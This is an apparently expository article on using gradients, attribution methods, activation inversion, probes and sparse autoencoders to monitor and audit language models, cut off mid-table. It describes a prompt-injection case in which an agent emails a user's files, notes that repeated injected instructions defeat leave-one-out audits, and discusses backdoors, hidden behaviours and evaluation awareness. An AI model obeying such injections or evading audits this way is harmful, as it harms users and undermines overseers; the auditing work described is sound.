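# Gradients and activation inversion as tools for monitoring and auditing neural networks

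## Forward computation, gradients and inversion

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights, whose values come from training on examples. In use the network computes in one direction, from an input such as a prompt or an image to an output such as the next word or a label. Gradient methods and activation inversion go the other way. A gradient method starts from an output and works back to the inputs, internal quantities or weights on which that output depends. Activation inversion starts from the numbers at some intermediate point of the computation and recovers, or at least describes, the input behind them. ("Activation inversion" is a convenient label, not a settled term.)

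Both families of methods interest people who monitor deployed networks, because nobody writes down the procedure that a trained network follows. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. The paper says that understanding these mechanisms would allow better monitoring during deployment, among other things.

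### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes a vector (a list of numbers), computes weighted sums of its entries, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer of weighted sums. A layer's output vector is called its activation.

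A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, and its layers then transform these vectors. As *Failure by Interference* (2025) describes, the model turns the final vector at the last position into one score per vocabulary entry (the logits), then turns these scores into probabilities. It picks the next token by sampling or by taking the most probable one.

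Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector entering a layer is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream. "The activation at layer 20, position 7" usually means the state of the residual stream at that layer and position.

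The residual stream is the natural place to attach a monitor because, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition, it is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions. Attention reads only from the current position and earlier ones, so only the activation at the last token of a prompt can carry information about the entire prompt.

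The residual stream is hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the whole stream, along with the weights that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. A single coordinate therefore has no meaning of its own, and any meaning must lie in directions. By their count, the first half of a 50-layer transformer also contains about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes a related difficulty called superposition, in which networks store more features than they have neurons by representing them as nearly perpendicular directions, and one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Someone with full access to a large model's activations therefore has thousands of numbers per token but no direct way to tell what they represent.

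### A network small enough to compute by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden units and one output.

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 2)

y = 3·h1 + h2

In the forward pass at the input x = (2, 1), the first sum is 2 − 1 = 1 and the second is 2 + 1 − 2 = 1. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The hidden layer's activation is h = (1, 1), and the output is y = 3·1 + 1 = 4.

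### The chain rule and the backward pass

A gradient lists the rates at which one number changes with each of several others. The last equation gives these rates for y and the hidden layer. If h1 increases slightly, y increases by three times as much, and if h2 increases, y increases by the same amount as h2. The gradient of y with respect to h is therefore (3, 1).

The inputs affect y only through h, so we compute the gradient with the chain rule, multiplying the rates of change along each route from an input to y and adding the products across routes. ReLU contributes a factor of 1 where its sum is positive and 0 where it is negative. At x = (2, 1), both sums are positive, so both factors are 1. For x1, the route through h1 contributes 3·1 and the route through h2 contributes 1·1, for a total of 4. For x2, the contributions are 3·(−1) and 1·1, for a total of −2. The gradient of y with respect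 to x is therefore (4, −2).

The same calculation can be written as multiplication by the Jacobian of h with respect to x, which is the table of all the rates between the two vectors. Its rows are (1, −1) for h1 and (1, 1) for h2, and multiplying the vector (3, 1) by it gives (4, −2). In a network with a hundred layers, the backward pass (also known as backpropagation) repeats this multiplication a hundred times, from the output down. Each step multiplies one vector, the gradient with respect to the current layer, by the Jacobian of the layer beneath. A calculation that started from the input would have to carry a whole matrix at each step, which takes far more computation. One backward pass gives the gradient of a single chosen number with respect to every input, activation and weight in the model. It requires keeping the activations from the forward pass in memory, and the extra computation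 matters for a model that serves live traffic.

During training, the chosen number is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. For language models, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For the small network, suppose the right answer at (2, 1) was 2 and the loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 2)². The loss is then 2, and its rate of change with y is y − 2 = 2. Every gradient further back doubles, so the gradient with respect to x becomes (8, −4). Training moves each weight a small step against its gradient and repeats this over many examples. An investigator can replace the loss with another number, such as the logit of one suspicious word or the score of a safety classifier, and leave the weights unchanged.

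### Gradients with respect to inputs, activations and weights

One backward pass produces three kinds of gradient, which are useful for different questions. In the table below, the first hidden unit is ReLU(a1·x1 + a2·x2) with weights a = (1, −1), and likewise for the second.

| Gradient of y with respect to | Value at x = (2, 1) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| the input x | (4, −2) | Which parts of this input would move the output if they changed slightly? |
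| the activation h | (3, 1) | Which internal quantities would move the output if they changed slightly? |
| the weights | (6, 3) into h1; (2, 1) into h2; (1, 1) into y | Which changes to the model itself would move its output on this input? |

The gradients for the weights into h1 are the input (2, 1) multiplied by 3, the gradient backpropagated to h1. A weight gradient therefore combines a layer's input with how much the output depended on that layer, and two inputs that produce similar weight gradients have something in common in both respects.

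Attribution scores use input and activation gradients to rank words or internal features by their contribution to an output. The justification, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that a small change in an input or activation changes the output by approximately the gradient times that change. In the small network, raising x1 from 2 to 2.1 should raise y by 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, and y does go from 4 to 4.4.

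The gradient's prediction goes wrong for large changes. If x1 is lowered to 0, the gradient predicts that y will fall by 8, to −4. In fact both hidden units switch off on the way, and y stops at 0. At this new point, x = (0, 1), the input gradient is (0, 0), which means only that small changes to the input leave y unchanged. Raising x1 far enough brings y back to 4, so x1 still matters.

Gradients describe a transformer's computation less exactly than a ReLU network's. In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, Golden (2025) found that multiplying a language model's ordinary Jacobian by the input does not reproduce the output, even at the input where he computed the Jacobian. He got a near-exact match, with a relative error of about one in a million, by treating the nonlinear parts of the model as constants when taking the gradient. But each new input sequence needed a new Jacobian.

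For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues treat a gradient ranking as a shortlist and recommend confirming it by intervention. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing an input or internal component, or replacing it with a neutral value such as zero or its average, and running the network again. Setting h1 to zero in the small network drops y from 4 to 1, so at this input h1 accounts for 3 of the 4. Ablation measures the effect that a gradient estimates, but it needs a separate forward pass for each component, which takes a great deal of compute across a large model. The replacement value can also put the network in a state that no real input would cause.

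Steering, the other common intervention, adds a vector to the activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. For example, adding (0, 2) to h above would raise y from 4 to 6. For language models, researchers often get the vector from contrasting examples. In *AuditBench*, a test bed for methods of finding hidden behaviours, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) took the difference in activations between paired prompts and added it to every token position at layer 40.

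### What inversion adds

Suppose we know the hidden activation h = (1, 1) but not the input. Since both units are on, x1 − x2 = 1 and x1 + x2 = 3. The only solution is x = (2, 1), so the inversion is exact.

The activation does not always determine the input. If h = (0, 1), we still know that x1 + x2 = 3, but we can infer from the zero only that x1 is no larger than x2. The inputs (1, 2) and (0, 3) both fit, because ReLU discards the information that would distinguish them. The output alone narrows down the input even less. The input (2, 4) gives y = 4, as (2, 1) does, but its activation is different, h = (0, 4), and its input gradient is (1, 1), whereas the gradient at (2, 1) is (4, −2).

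A gradient describes what would change an output, while an inversion identifies the input that produced a state, so neither can replace the other. The gradient (3, 1) at the hidden layer doesn't reveal the input values 2 and 1, and the recovered input (2, 1) doesn't show that the output rises with the first number and falls with the second. An investigator who has a prompt and an alarming reply needs a gradient or an ablation to find which words led to the reply. If an activation from the incident was stored but the prompt wasn't, the investigator needs an inversion to recover the prompt.

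Separate mathematical and experimental work examines whether a real language model's activations determine the prompt exactly. Many methods have the more modest goal of describing in words what an activation contains. Gradients can also be used for inversion. One way to invert an activation is to guess an input, measure how far its activation is from the target, and use the gradient of that distance to improve the guess.

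### Monitors and audits

A monitor is an automatic check that scores a model's inputs, outputs or internals while the model is in use. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) surveys monitors for systems like self-driving cars. These run alongside the network and raise an alert without modifying the network. One simple design records the range of values that each hidden neuron takes during training and flags any later input that drives a neuron outside its range. For language models, a popular choice is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) attributes the probe's appeal to efficiency, because it reuses features that the model has already computed, while a text-based check requires a second language model to process the whole output.

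A monitor must use little enough compute to run on all or a large share of the traffic, and it must classify each case by a fixed rule without human review. An audit is a deliberate investigation of a model or an incident. Auditors can run many backward passes on a single case, follow up odd results and compare several methods. They need access, and they must produce evidence that would convince a sceptic.

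*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses "auditing" in a stricter sense, only for work in which outside parties use non-public information to check a developer's systems, practices and safety claims. Technical work on a model's internals is one part of such an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues define "alignment auditing" more narrowly, as the investigation of AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours, which is the sense relevant to gradients and inversion.

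*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several grades of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and look at outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor may also see some activations. Gradients require white-box access, or remote access that lets the auditor run arbitrary computations on the model without being able to copy its weights. An auditor with grey-box access could therefore attempt to invert activations but be unable to compute gradients.

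Casper and colleagues argue that deeper access allows much more scrutiny. That seems right about what an auditor could do, but it is less clear what auditors achieve with that access. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator various tools for identifying hidden behaviour in models. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with its best black-box tool. Tools that used the model's internals helped on some targets but did worse than the best black-box tools, and steering towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The investigator was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a more capable one might have made better use of the same evidence.

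### Measures and test settings

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. This rate depends on the threshold, the score above which the detector flags a case. AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still be unusable. A detector that ranks every bad case above 99% of harmless ones, but below the remaining 1%, has an AUROC of 0.99. Any threshold that catches a bad case also flags that 1% of harmless cases, which means at least 10,000 false alarms a day on a service with a million harmless requests a day. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes two detectors from earlier work. One had an AUROC of 0.998 but may not have been identifying malicious content, and the other had an AUROC of 0.94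 but could lower the success rate once people acted on its output.

Small tests can also mislead. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) reports that a monitor for corrupted memory raised no false alarms in 144 passes, but calculates that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.06% at 95% confidence.

Much of the testing concerns planted flaws such as backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The hidden unit h2 above roughly illustrates why backdoors are hard to find. It stays at zero whenever x1 + x2 is below 2, so a tester who tries only such inputs will never see it activate, and the input gradients at those points don't reveal it either.

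A model organism is a model that researchers have trained to have a known flaw so that they can check whether a detection method finds it. *AuditBench* contains 56 model organisms, with 14 hidden behaviours among them. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. A method that succeeds on one kind of model organism may therefore fail on another, or on a flaw that nobody planted.

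Evaluation awareness is a model's internal recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions it. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during the test, which would make its answers poor evidence of how it will behave in use. The recognition may be visible only in the model's activations, if it is visible at all.

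## Tracing an output back to the words of the prompt

An auditor can use attribution scores for the words in a long prompt to decide which part to examine first. Most methods start from the gradient of one output number with respect to the input, and differ in how they turn that gradient into scores.

### Gradient times input

A gradient measures how fast the output changes with each input, but not the input's size, so the simplest score multiplies each gradient component by the input's value. In the small network at x = (2, 1), the gradient is (4, −2), so x1 scores 4 × 2 = 8 and x2 scores −2 × 1 = −2. A positive score means that the input raised the output.

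These scores add up to 6, but the output is 4. The difference comes from the bias of −2 in h2, which lowers y by 2 and belongs to neither input. In a transformer, as Golden found, the ordinary Jacobian times the input does not reproduce the output either, but the discrepancy has no such simple source.

Multiplying gradient by input gives one product for each of the hundreds or thousands of entries in a token's embedding. Adding these products gives the token a single signed score. Some methods instead take the length (the norm) of the vector of products, or of the gradient alone. A length is never negative, so it can't be used to tell a sentence that urged an action from one that warned against it.

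### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradient times input fails where the output has saturated, meaning that it no longer changes with the input. For example, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though y would drop to 0 if x were 0.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, can credit an input even when the gradient at that input is zero. The user picks a baseline that stands for "no input", averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, and multiplies the average by the distance between them. Suppose the output rises by the same amount as x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. From a baseline of 0 to an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is ½, and ½ ×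 2 = 1, which is how much x raised the output.

The scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In the small network, with (0, 0) as the baseline, h1 is on for the whole path to (2, 1), and h2 is on only for the last third. The average gradient along the path is (10/3, −8/3), and the scores are about 6.67 and −2.67, which sum to 4.

The scores depend heavily on the baseline. If we start from (0, 1) instead, x1 scores 4 and x2 scores 0, because the baseline already contains x2. Both sets of scores are correct, but for different comparisons. Text has no obvious baseline. People often use embeddings of all zeros, which don't correspond to any word.

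In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) plotted the gradients at points along such a path. Near the baseline, where the input resembles no real text, the gradients were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to give the first few positions a lot of attention regardless of what they contain. In one example, the plain gradient traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia", while integrated gradients put much of the weight on early tokens, which obscured the link to "Columbia". Integrated gradients also took about 20 times as much computation, since each point on the path needs its own backward pass.

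*GrAInS* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion. In both language and vision-language models, it found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. It used these methods to choose tokens for steering a model, so the disagreement may come from different measures of success. I wouldn't assume either ranking holds for a new model without testing it.

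### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, changes the rule for the backward pass. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that LRP starts with the output value as "relevance" and passes this down layer by layer. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below it, and the total stays the same at every layer.

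In the small network, the output of 4 splits into 3 for h1 and 1 for h2. In h1, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes −1, so the relevance of 3 becomes 6 for x1 and −3 for x2. In h2, x1 contributes 2 and x2 contributes 1, so they split the relevance of 1 two to one. The totals are 6.67 for x1 and −2.67 for x2, the same as integrated gradients from zero, though the two methods need not agree in a deeper network. If the bias in h2 also takes a share, the inputs get 8 and −2, which is gradient times input again.

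Because of this connection, LRP takes little compute. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses it as the input times a modified gradient, which one backward pass computes with altered local rules at the nonlinear functions, attention and normalisation. Someone has to write those rules for every type of operation in the model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) tries to avoid this work by applying the rules to the nodes of the graph that software already builds for the backward pass, so that the same code works across architectures.

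It is hard to say in general how much the choice of rule matters. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) replaced one attention rule with another and found similar rankings, with correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two settings. Those were models of cell biology, so the result may not hold for a chat model.

### Choosing the output to explain

All these methods explain a single number, and the explanation depends on which number is used. The simplest option is the logit of one token. But a word in the prompt can raise that logit while raising every other token's logit just as much, so it gets a high score without affecting which token the model chooses.

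A contrastive target removes this effect by taking the difference between two logits, so a word that raises both equally scores zero. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used such a target to find which parts of a prompt make a model classify it as a test. The experimenters told Phi-3 models to answer either "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and applied integrated gradients, with 50 steps, to the difference between the two logits. They used 300 generated prompts and zeroed the gradients for their own instructions, so that only words in the prompt under study could receive a nonzero score.

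The gradient of a token's log-probability already compares the token with its alternatives. If the model gives the token probability p, the gradient is (1 − p) times the difference between the token's logit gradient and the average logit gradient of all other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The usual target for explaining a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In the gradient of that sum, a token with probability 0.999 has a weight of 0.001, while one with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.5. The scores may therefore mostly explain choices of phrasing where several options were likely, and explain little about the parts of the answer that had high probability.

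Long answers cause another problem, because each token depends on earlier tokens of the answer as well as on the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence back through the earlier tokens to the prompt. Suppose a final answer depends 20% directly on a document and 80% on a plan the model wrote first, and the plan depends 90% on the document. The document's total share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92, whereas a method that counted only the direct link would give 0.2.

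### Which sentence made the agent act

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, and the agent instead emails the user's files to a stranger. The page contains a prompt injection, text that an attacker planted so that the model would treat it as an instruction. One attack template in *AttriGuard* (2026) presents the attacker's text as an important message from the user. An auditor has the full log and wants to know which sentence caused the email.

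The auditor would replay the log up to the point where the agent chose a tool, and use the logit of the email tool minus the logit of the expected harmless action as the target. One backward pass gives a score for every token, and adding these up by sentence gives a shortlist. The auditor would then delete the top sentence and rerun the agent. If the agent wrote out a plan before acting, the auditor must also trace the scores back through the plan, or the agent's own words will get most of the credit.

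The position of the target token matters. If every tool call opens with the same formatting, the first token would have appeared in any call, so tracing it back to the prompt doesn't explain why the model made this one. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) proves a version of this for instructions hidden in images, where gradients of the first token's probability fail if the attacked answer and the normal answer begin with the same token. The paper instead takes the gradient of the length of a hidden vector, which doesn't depend on any particular word.

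Locating the injected sentence matters even when a detector has already raised an alarm. In product reviews, for example, finding it can identify the malicious reviewer (*PromptLocate*, 2025). *PIShield* (2025) points out that this kind of tracing begins only after something else has flagged the output.

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou et al., 2025) tested how well attribution finds injected text in long documents. The documents were stories, meeting transcripts and sets of Wikipedia paragraphs, averaging 10,600 to 18,400 words. An instruction to give a particular wrong answer was inserted at five random places in each document, which was then cut into 100-word passages. Each method picked five passages as most responsible for Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answer. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) added a method based on attention weights to the same comparison.

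| Method | Score for a passage | Share of picks that were malicious | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Size of the gradient of the answer's probability, summed over tokens | 5–8% | 7–11 |
| Leave-one-out | Drop in the answer's probability when the passage is missing | 17–21% | 182–464 |
| Shapley values | Average effect of adding the passage to various sets of others | 68–79% | 418–1,043 |
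| Single text | Probability of the answer with only this passage as context | 94–98% | 4–5 |
| TracLLM | Repeated halving of groups of passages, keeping the highest scorers | 94–98% | 359–645 |
| AttnTrace | Attention from the answer to the passage's top five tokens, averaged over random subsets of passages | 96–99% | 19–44 |

The gradient performed very poorly. About six of the 100 to 180 passages in each document contained injected text, so picking at random would be right 3% to 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that gradients become noisy in long contexts. But their baseline was crude. It used the size of the raw gradient, without its sign and without multiplying it by the input. Neither paper tested either of the better methods, integrated gradients and LRP, on this task, so the result is evidence only against plain gradient size.

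Leave-one-out fails for a clearer reason, which is that deleting one copy of a repeated instruction leaves the other to produce the same output. Let x1 be 1 if the first of two copies is present and 0 if it is not, define x2 the same way for the second copy, and let y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). With both copies present, y is 1, and deleting either one leaves it at 1, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero. The gradient also gives both zero, because the output is saturated. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives each copy ½, and the single-text method gives each 1. An attacker who repeats an instruction can therefore defeat an auditor who deletes one sentence at a time.

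Single-text scoring has the reverse weakness. It can miss passages that affect the output only in combination. In y = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), for example, neither input does anything alone. When Wang and colleagues built attacks of this kind against GPT-4o-mini, single-text scoring found 14% of the malicious passages and TracLLM found 95%. So the auditor in the email case should test suspicious sentences alone, delete them one by one, and delete them in groups.

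AttnTrace's success is a little surprising, because attention weights have a poor reputation as explanations. They record where a model takes information from, but changing them often doesn't change the output. Injected instructions may be an unusually favourable case, because the model has to attend to them closely to follow them. Wang and colleagues also checked the result by removing the five passages that AttnTrace picked, which cut the success rate of a basic attack with three copies from 77% to 1%. They suggest running the method on an open model when the defender can't access the original, which assumes that both models respond to the same sentences.

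### Testing scores by removing words

In the injection experiments, the experimenters knew the right answer because they had planted it. For ordinary text, nobody knows which words a model relied on, so researchers test the scores by ablation, removing the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the log-probability of the original output falls. They call a ranking faithful if the fall is large. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a second test, in which researchers remove many combinations of passages and check whether the scores predict the relative size of the effects. This test is more demanding because a method can get the top few words right and the rest of the ranking wrong.

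As with other ablations, part of the drop in both tests may come from giving the model unnatural text. Duplicates and prior knowledge can also hide a passage's influence. If an important sentence appears twice, removing one copy changes nothing. A model that learned in training that Paris is the capital of France will give the same answer after the passage stating it is removed, so the test will mark that passage as irrelevant even if the model used it.

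### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues' three methods, the Jacobian Scopes, use the same formula. Let y be the model's final hidden vector, and let J be the Jacobian of y with respect to one token's embedding. The user chooses a direction v in the space of y, and the token's influence is the length of vᵀJ. This length measures the furthest that a tiny change of fixed size in the embedding could move y along v. One backward pass gives the influence of every token in the prompt.

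- Semantic Scope sets v to the direction that produces one chosen token's logit, so it measures the size of an ordinary logit gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole next-token distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of y itself. Lengthening y scales up all the logits together and makes the model more confident, so this shows which tokens control its certainty.

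Fisher Scope scores tokens using the second-order term of the KL divergence, the natural measure of change in a distribution. An ordinary gradient method would score every token zero, because the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and positive otherwise, so its gradient at the actual input is always zero. Liu and colleagues can compute the second-order term from the logits and J without extra passes. They keep a single direction, which accounts for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, but using 256 directions improved the results only slightly.

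One experiment compared the Scopes with integrated gradients and gradient times input on six small models, two each from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The models predicted the last word of a story passage in one task and translated German to English in the other, with 1,000 passages for each task. Each method's score was the average fall in log-probability when the tokens it ranked in the top 5%, 10% and 20% were replaced with zeros. The best Scope beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. One comparison was inconclusive, and integrated gradients won on translation with the larger Gemma model.

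The margins were small, ranging from 0.03 to 0.16 across the ten wins. On LLaMA-3.2 1B and story passages, for example, the average fall was 1.32 for the best Scope, 1.28 for gradient times input and 0.26 for random tokens. Liu and colleagues picked the best of three Scopes and the best of two older methods using the same passages on which they then compared them, which slightly favours the Scopes.

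Fisher and Temperature Scope, which don't use the target word, usually did at least as well as methods that do. An auditor who can't tell which token of a reply was decisive could use one of them without having to choose a target. But their scores have no sign, so they don't distinguish words that made the reply more likely from words that made it less likely.

Liu and colleagues repeated every test with padding tokens instead of zeros as the replacement, and a Scope method was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations. That supports their overall claim, but the individual rankings changed. On translation with the larger Gemma model, Temperature Scope went from the worst of the five gradient methods to the best. On story passages with the smaller Gemma model, Fisher Scope's lead over random deletion shrank from 1.25 to 0.17. An ablation score evidently depends on the replacement as well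 as the attribution method, so an auditor who reports one should try at least two replacements.

### Hessian-enhanced token attribution

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, start from the saturation problem and argue that a gradient of zero can hide real influence. Their score for a token has three parts:

score = M × (0.5 × S + 0.5 × I)

M traces attention from the token through the layers to the predicted word, and is zero for tokens with no path to that word. S measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. I is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the token present and with it masked.

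Curvature comes from the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. For 512 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, this table would have about two million rows, so HETA estimates S by multiplying the Hessian by random vectors without writing out the table.

Curvature does not obviously cure saturation. The function y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is flat around x = 2, so its gradient and second derivative there are both 0. Pramanik and colleagues offer the smooth function log(1 + eᶻ) as an example, but when z is very negative, its first and second derivatives are both close to eᶻ, so both approach 0. In these cases the attribution would have to come from the masking term I, which is a form of ablation.

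Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA with nine other methods on GPT-J 6B, Phi-3-Medium, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-3B. One of their measures, Soft-NC, perturbs tokens according to their scores and records how much the output distribution shifts. On a task about long-range links between words, they report that HETA scored between 9.9 and 10.8 on the three larger models, while the best competitor on each scored between 1.55 and 2.15. This kind of test suits HETA, because HETA's own score includes the shift in the output distribution when a token is masked.

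They also built 2,000 test paragraphs, each with an irrelevant story segment followed by a science segment containing the answer to a question. HETA scored 4.25 to 5.10 for putting weight on the science segment, the next best method scored 3.35 to 3.78, and integrated gradients scored below zero. I would treat these numbers with caution. The paper defines the score as the weight on the science segment minus the weight on the story segment, with all weights adding up to 1, so no score should exceed 1. The science segment also always comes second, next to the question, which would reward any method that favours recent text. Two GPT models, rather than human annotators, labelled the relevant words.

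Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA takes more time and memory than competing methods and becomes less efficient on long texts. For the 70-billion-parameter model, they computed curvature in only the last six layers. These limits make HETA practical at most for examining a single incident, and it is less efficient on the long retrieved pages where an auditor would most want help.

### Randomising the weights

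A heatmap over words can look sensible without reflecting the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a simple test for this, which replaces the weights of a trained image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputes the attributions. Random weights erase what the network learned, so an attribution that explains that learning should change. Plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, produced nearly the same heatmap as before because it was highlighting the edges in the image.

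The small network shows how such a failure can happen. Swapping its output weights gives y = h1 + 3·h2. At (2, 1) the output is still 4, and gradient times input changes from 8 and −2 to 8 and 2. The second input now raises the output instead of lowering it, but a heatmap of absolute values would look the same.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) later found that many methods with modified backward rules, including some forms of LRP, are nearly insensitive to the weights of later layers. Binder and colleagues (2023) criticised the randomisation test itself. Randomising the upper layers leaves the activations below them intact, and strongly active channels are still likely to matter afterwards, so even a good explanation should change only to a limited extent. They also showed that noise can score well, because it changes every time. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence for a method, but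 failing it badly is still a good reason to distrust the method.

Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, say that these checks, along with a parallel dispute over attention weights, pushed researchers towards interventions. A heatmap has to be readable as well as faithful. When Eidt and Feldhus gave 18 computer science students an interface for several kinds of model analysis, the heatmap of word scores got the lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5. An auditor who has to persuade someone else would probably do better to show how the agent behaves with and without the suspect sentence.

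## Tracing an output back to internal features

Scores for individual words can't be meaningfully averaged across prompts. If a model has given bad advice in reply to 35 different questions, an auditor can score the words of each question, but the fifth word of one question has nothing to do with the fifth word of another. A feature inside the network can recur across prompts, so its scores can be averaged. If the same internal direction contributes to most of the bad answers, its average score will stand out, while the effects of each prompt's wording will tend to cancel. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, give this reason for scoring internal features in their work at OpenAI.

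### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition makes single neurons poor features, and Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads also mix several concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, simple network that learns a better set of units. It rewrites an activation a as a sum:

a ≈ b + f1·d1 + f2·d2 + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a latent, and each f is a non-negative number measuring how active that latent is. The term b is the same for every input. The SAE is trained to reconstruct a accurately with few latents active at once. An SAE can have far more latents than the activation has entries, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically use two million.

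Suppose an activation has two entries, b is zero, and the SAE has learned the directions d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals both 1.2·d1 + 1.6·d2 and 2·d3, but the penalty is lower for the second version because it uses only one latent. If text about fraud regularly pushes activations along d3, then d3 serves as a fraud latent. People label latents by reading the passages that activate them most and by checking which vocabulary words their directions make more likely.

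The latents may still miss the concept an auditor cares about. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe this problem for a related kind of dictionary. A dictionary that is too small has no entry for some concepts, and a larger one tends to split a concept into many narrow ones. The team wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A narrow feature can also take over some of the cases a general feature would cover, so that the general feature represents something like "US cities except New York and Los Angeles".

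Splitting weakens the case for averaging. If a concept is spread over ten latents, each active on a few prompts, its score is divided among them, and it's possible that none will reach the top of the list. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand, which is slow and loses information. They also point to newer SAEs that learn broad and narrow features together.

### Estimating the effect of an ablation

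The direct test of a latent is to ablate it and see whether the completion becomes less likely, meaning that its loss L (the negative log-probability) rises. Let a be the activation at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation over a large set of prompts, and d the latent's direction, with length 1. Mean ablation sets the component of a along d to its average value by subtracting ((a − ā)·d)d from a.

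For a small move along d, the loss changes at the rate g·d, where g is the gradient of L with respect to a. Multiplying the rate by the distance moved gives the first-order (Taylor) estimate of the change in loss:

δ = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

A positive δ means that ablating the latent would raise the loss, so the latent was helping to produce the completion.

Measuring the real change takes a separate forward pass for every latent, or two million passes at each token position. An auditor can compute δ with one forward pass and one backward pass, which give a and g at every position, followed by two dot products for each latent.

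This is a version of attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a shortcut for activation patching. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt and reruns the model. Attribution patching estimates the resulting change in output by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two values. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. Attribution patching scores all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass.

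Dupre la Tour and Mossing simplify by using the activation's component along d instead of the latent's own activity f. The two can differ: in the example above, the SAE leaves d1 at zero, but the activation's component along d1 is 1.2. A latent can therefore score well because it points in roughly the same direction as another latent that contributes to the output.

### What could cause an output and what did

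The table applies the formula to three invented latents at one token.

| Latent | g·d | (a − ā)·d | δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
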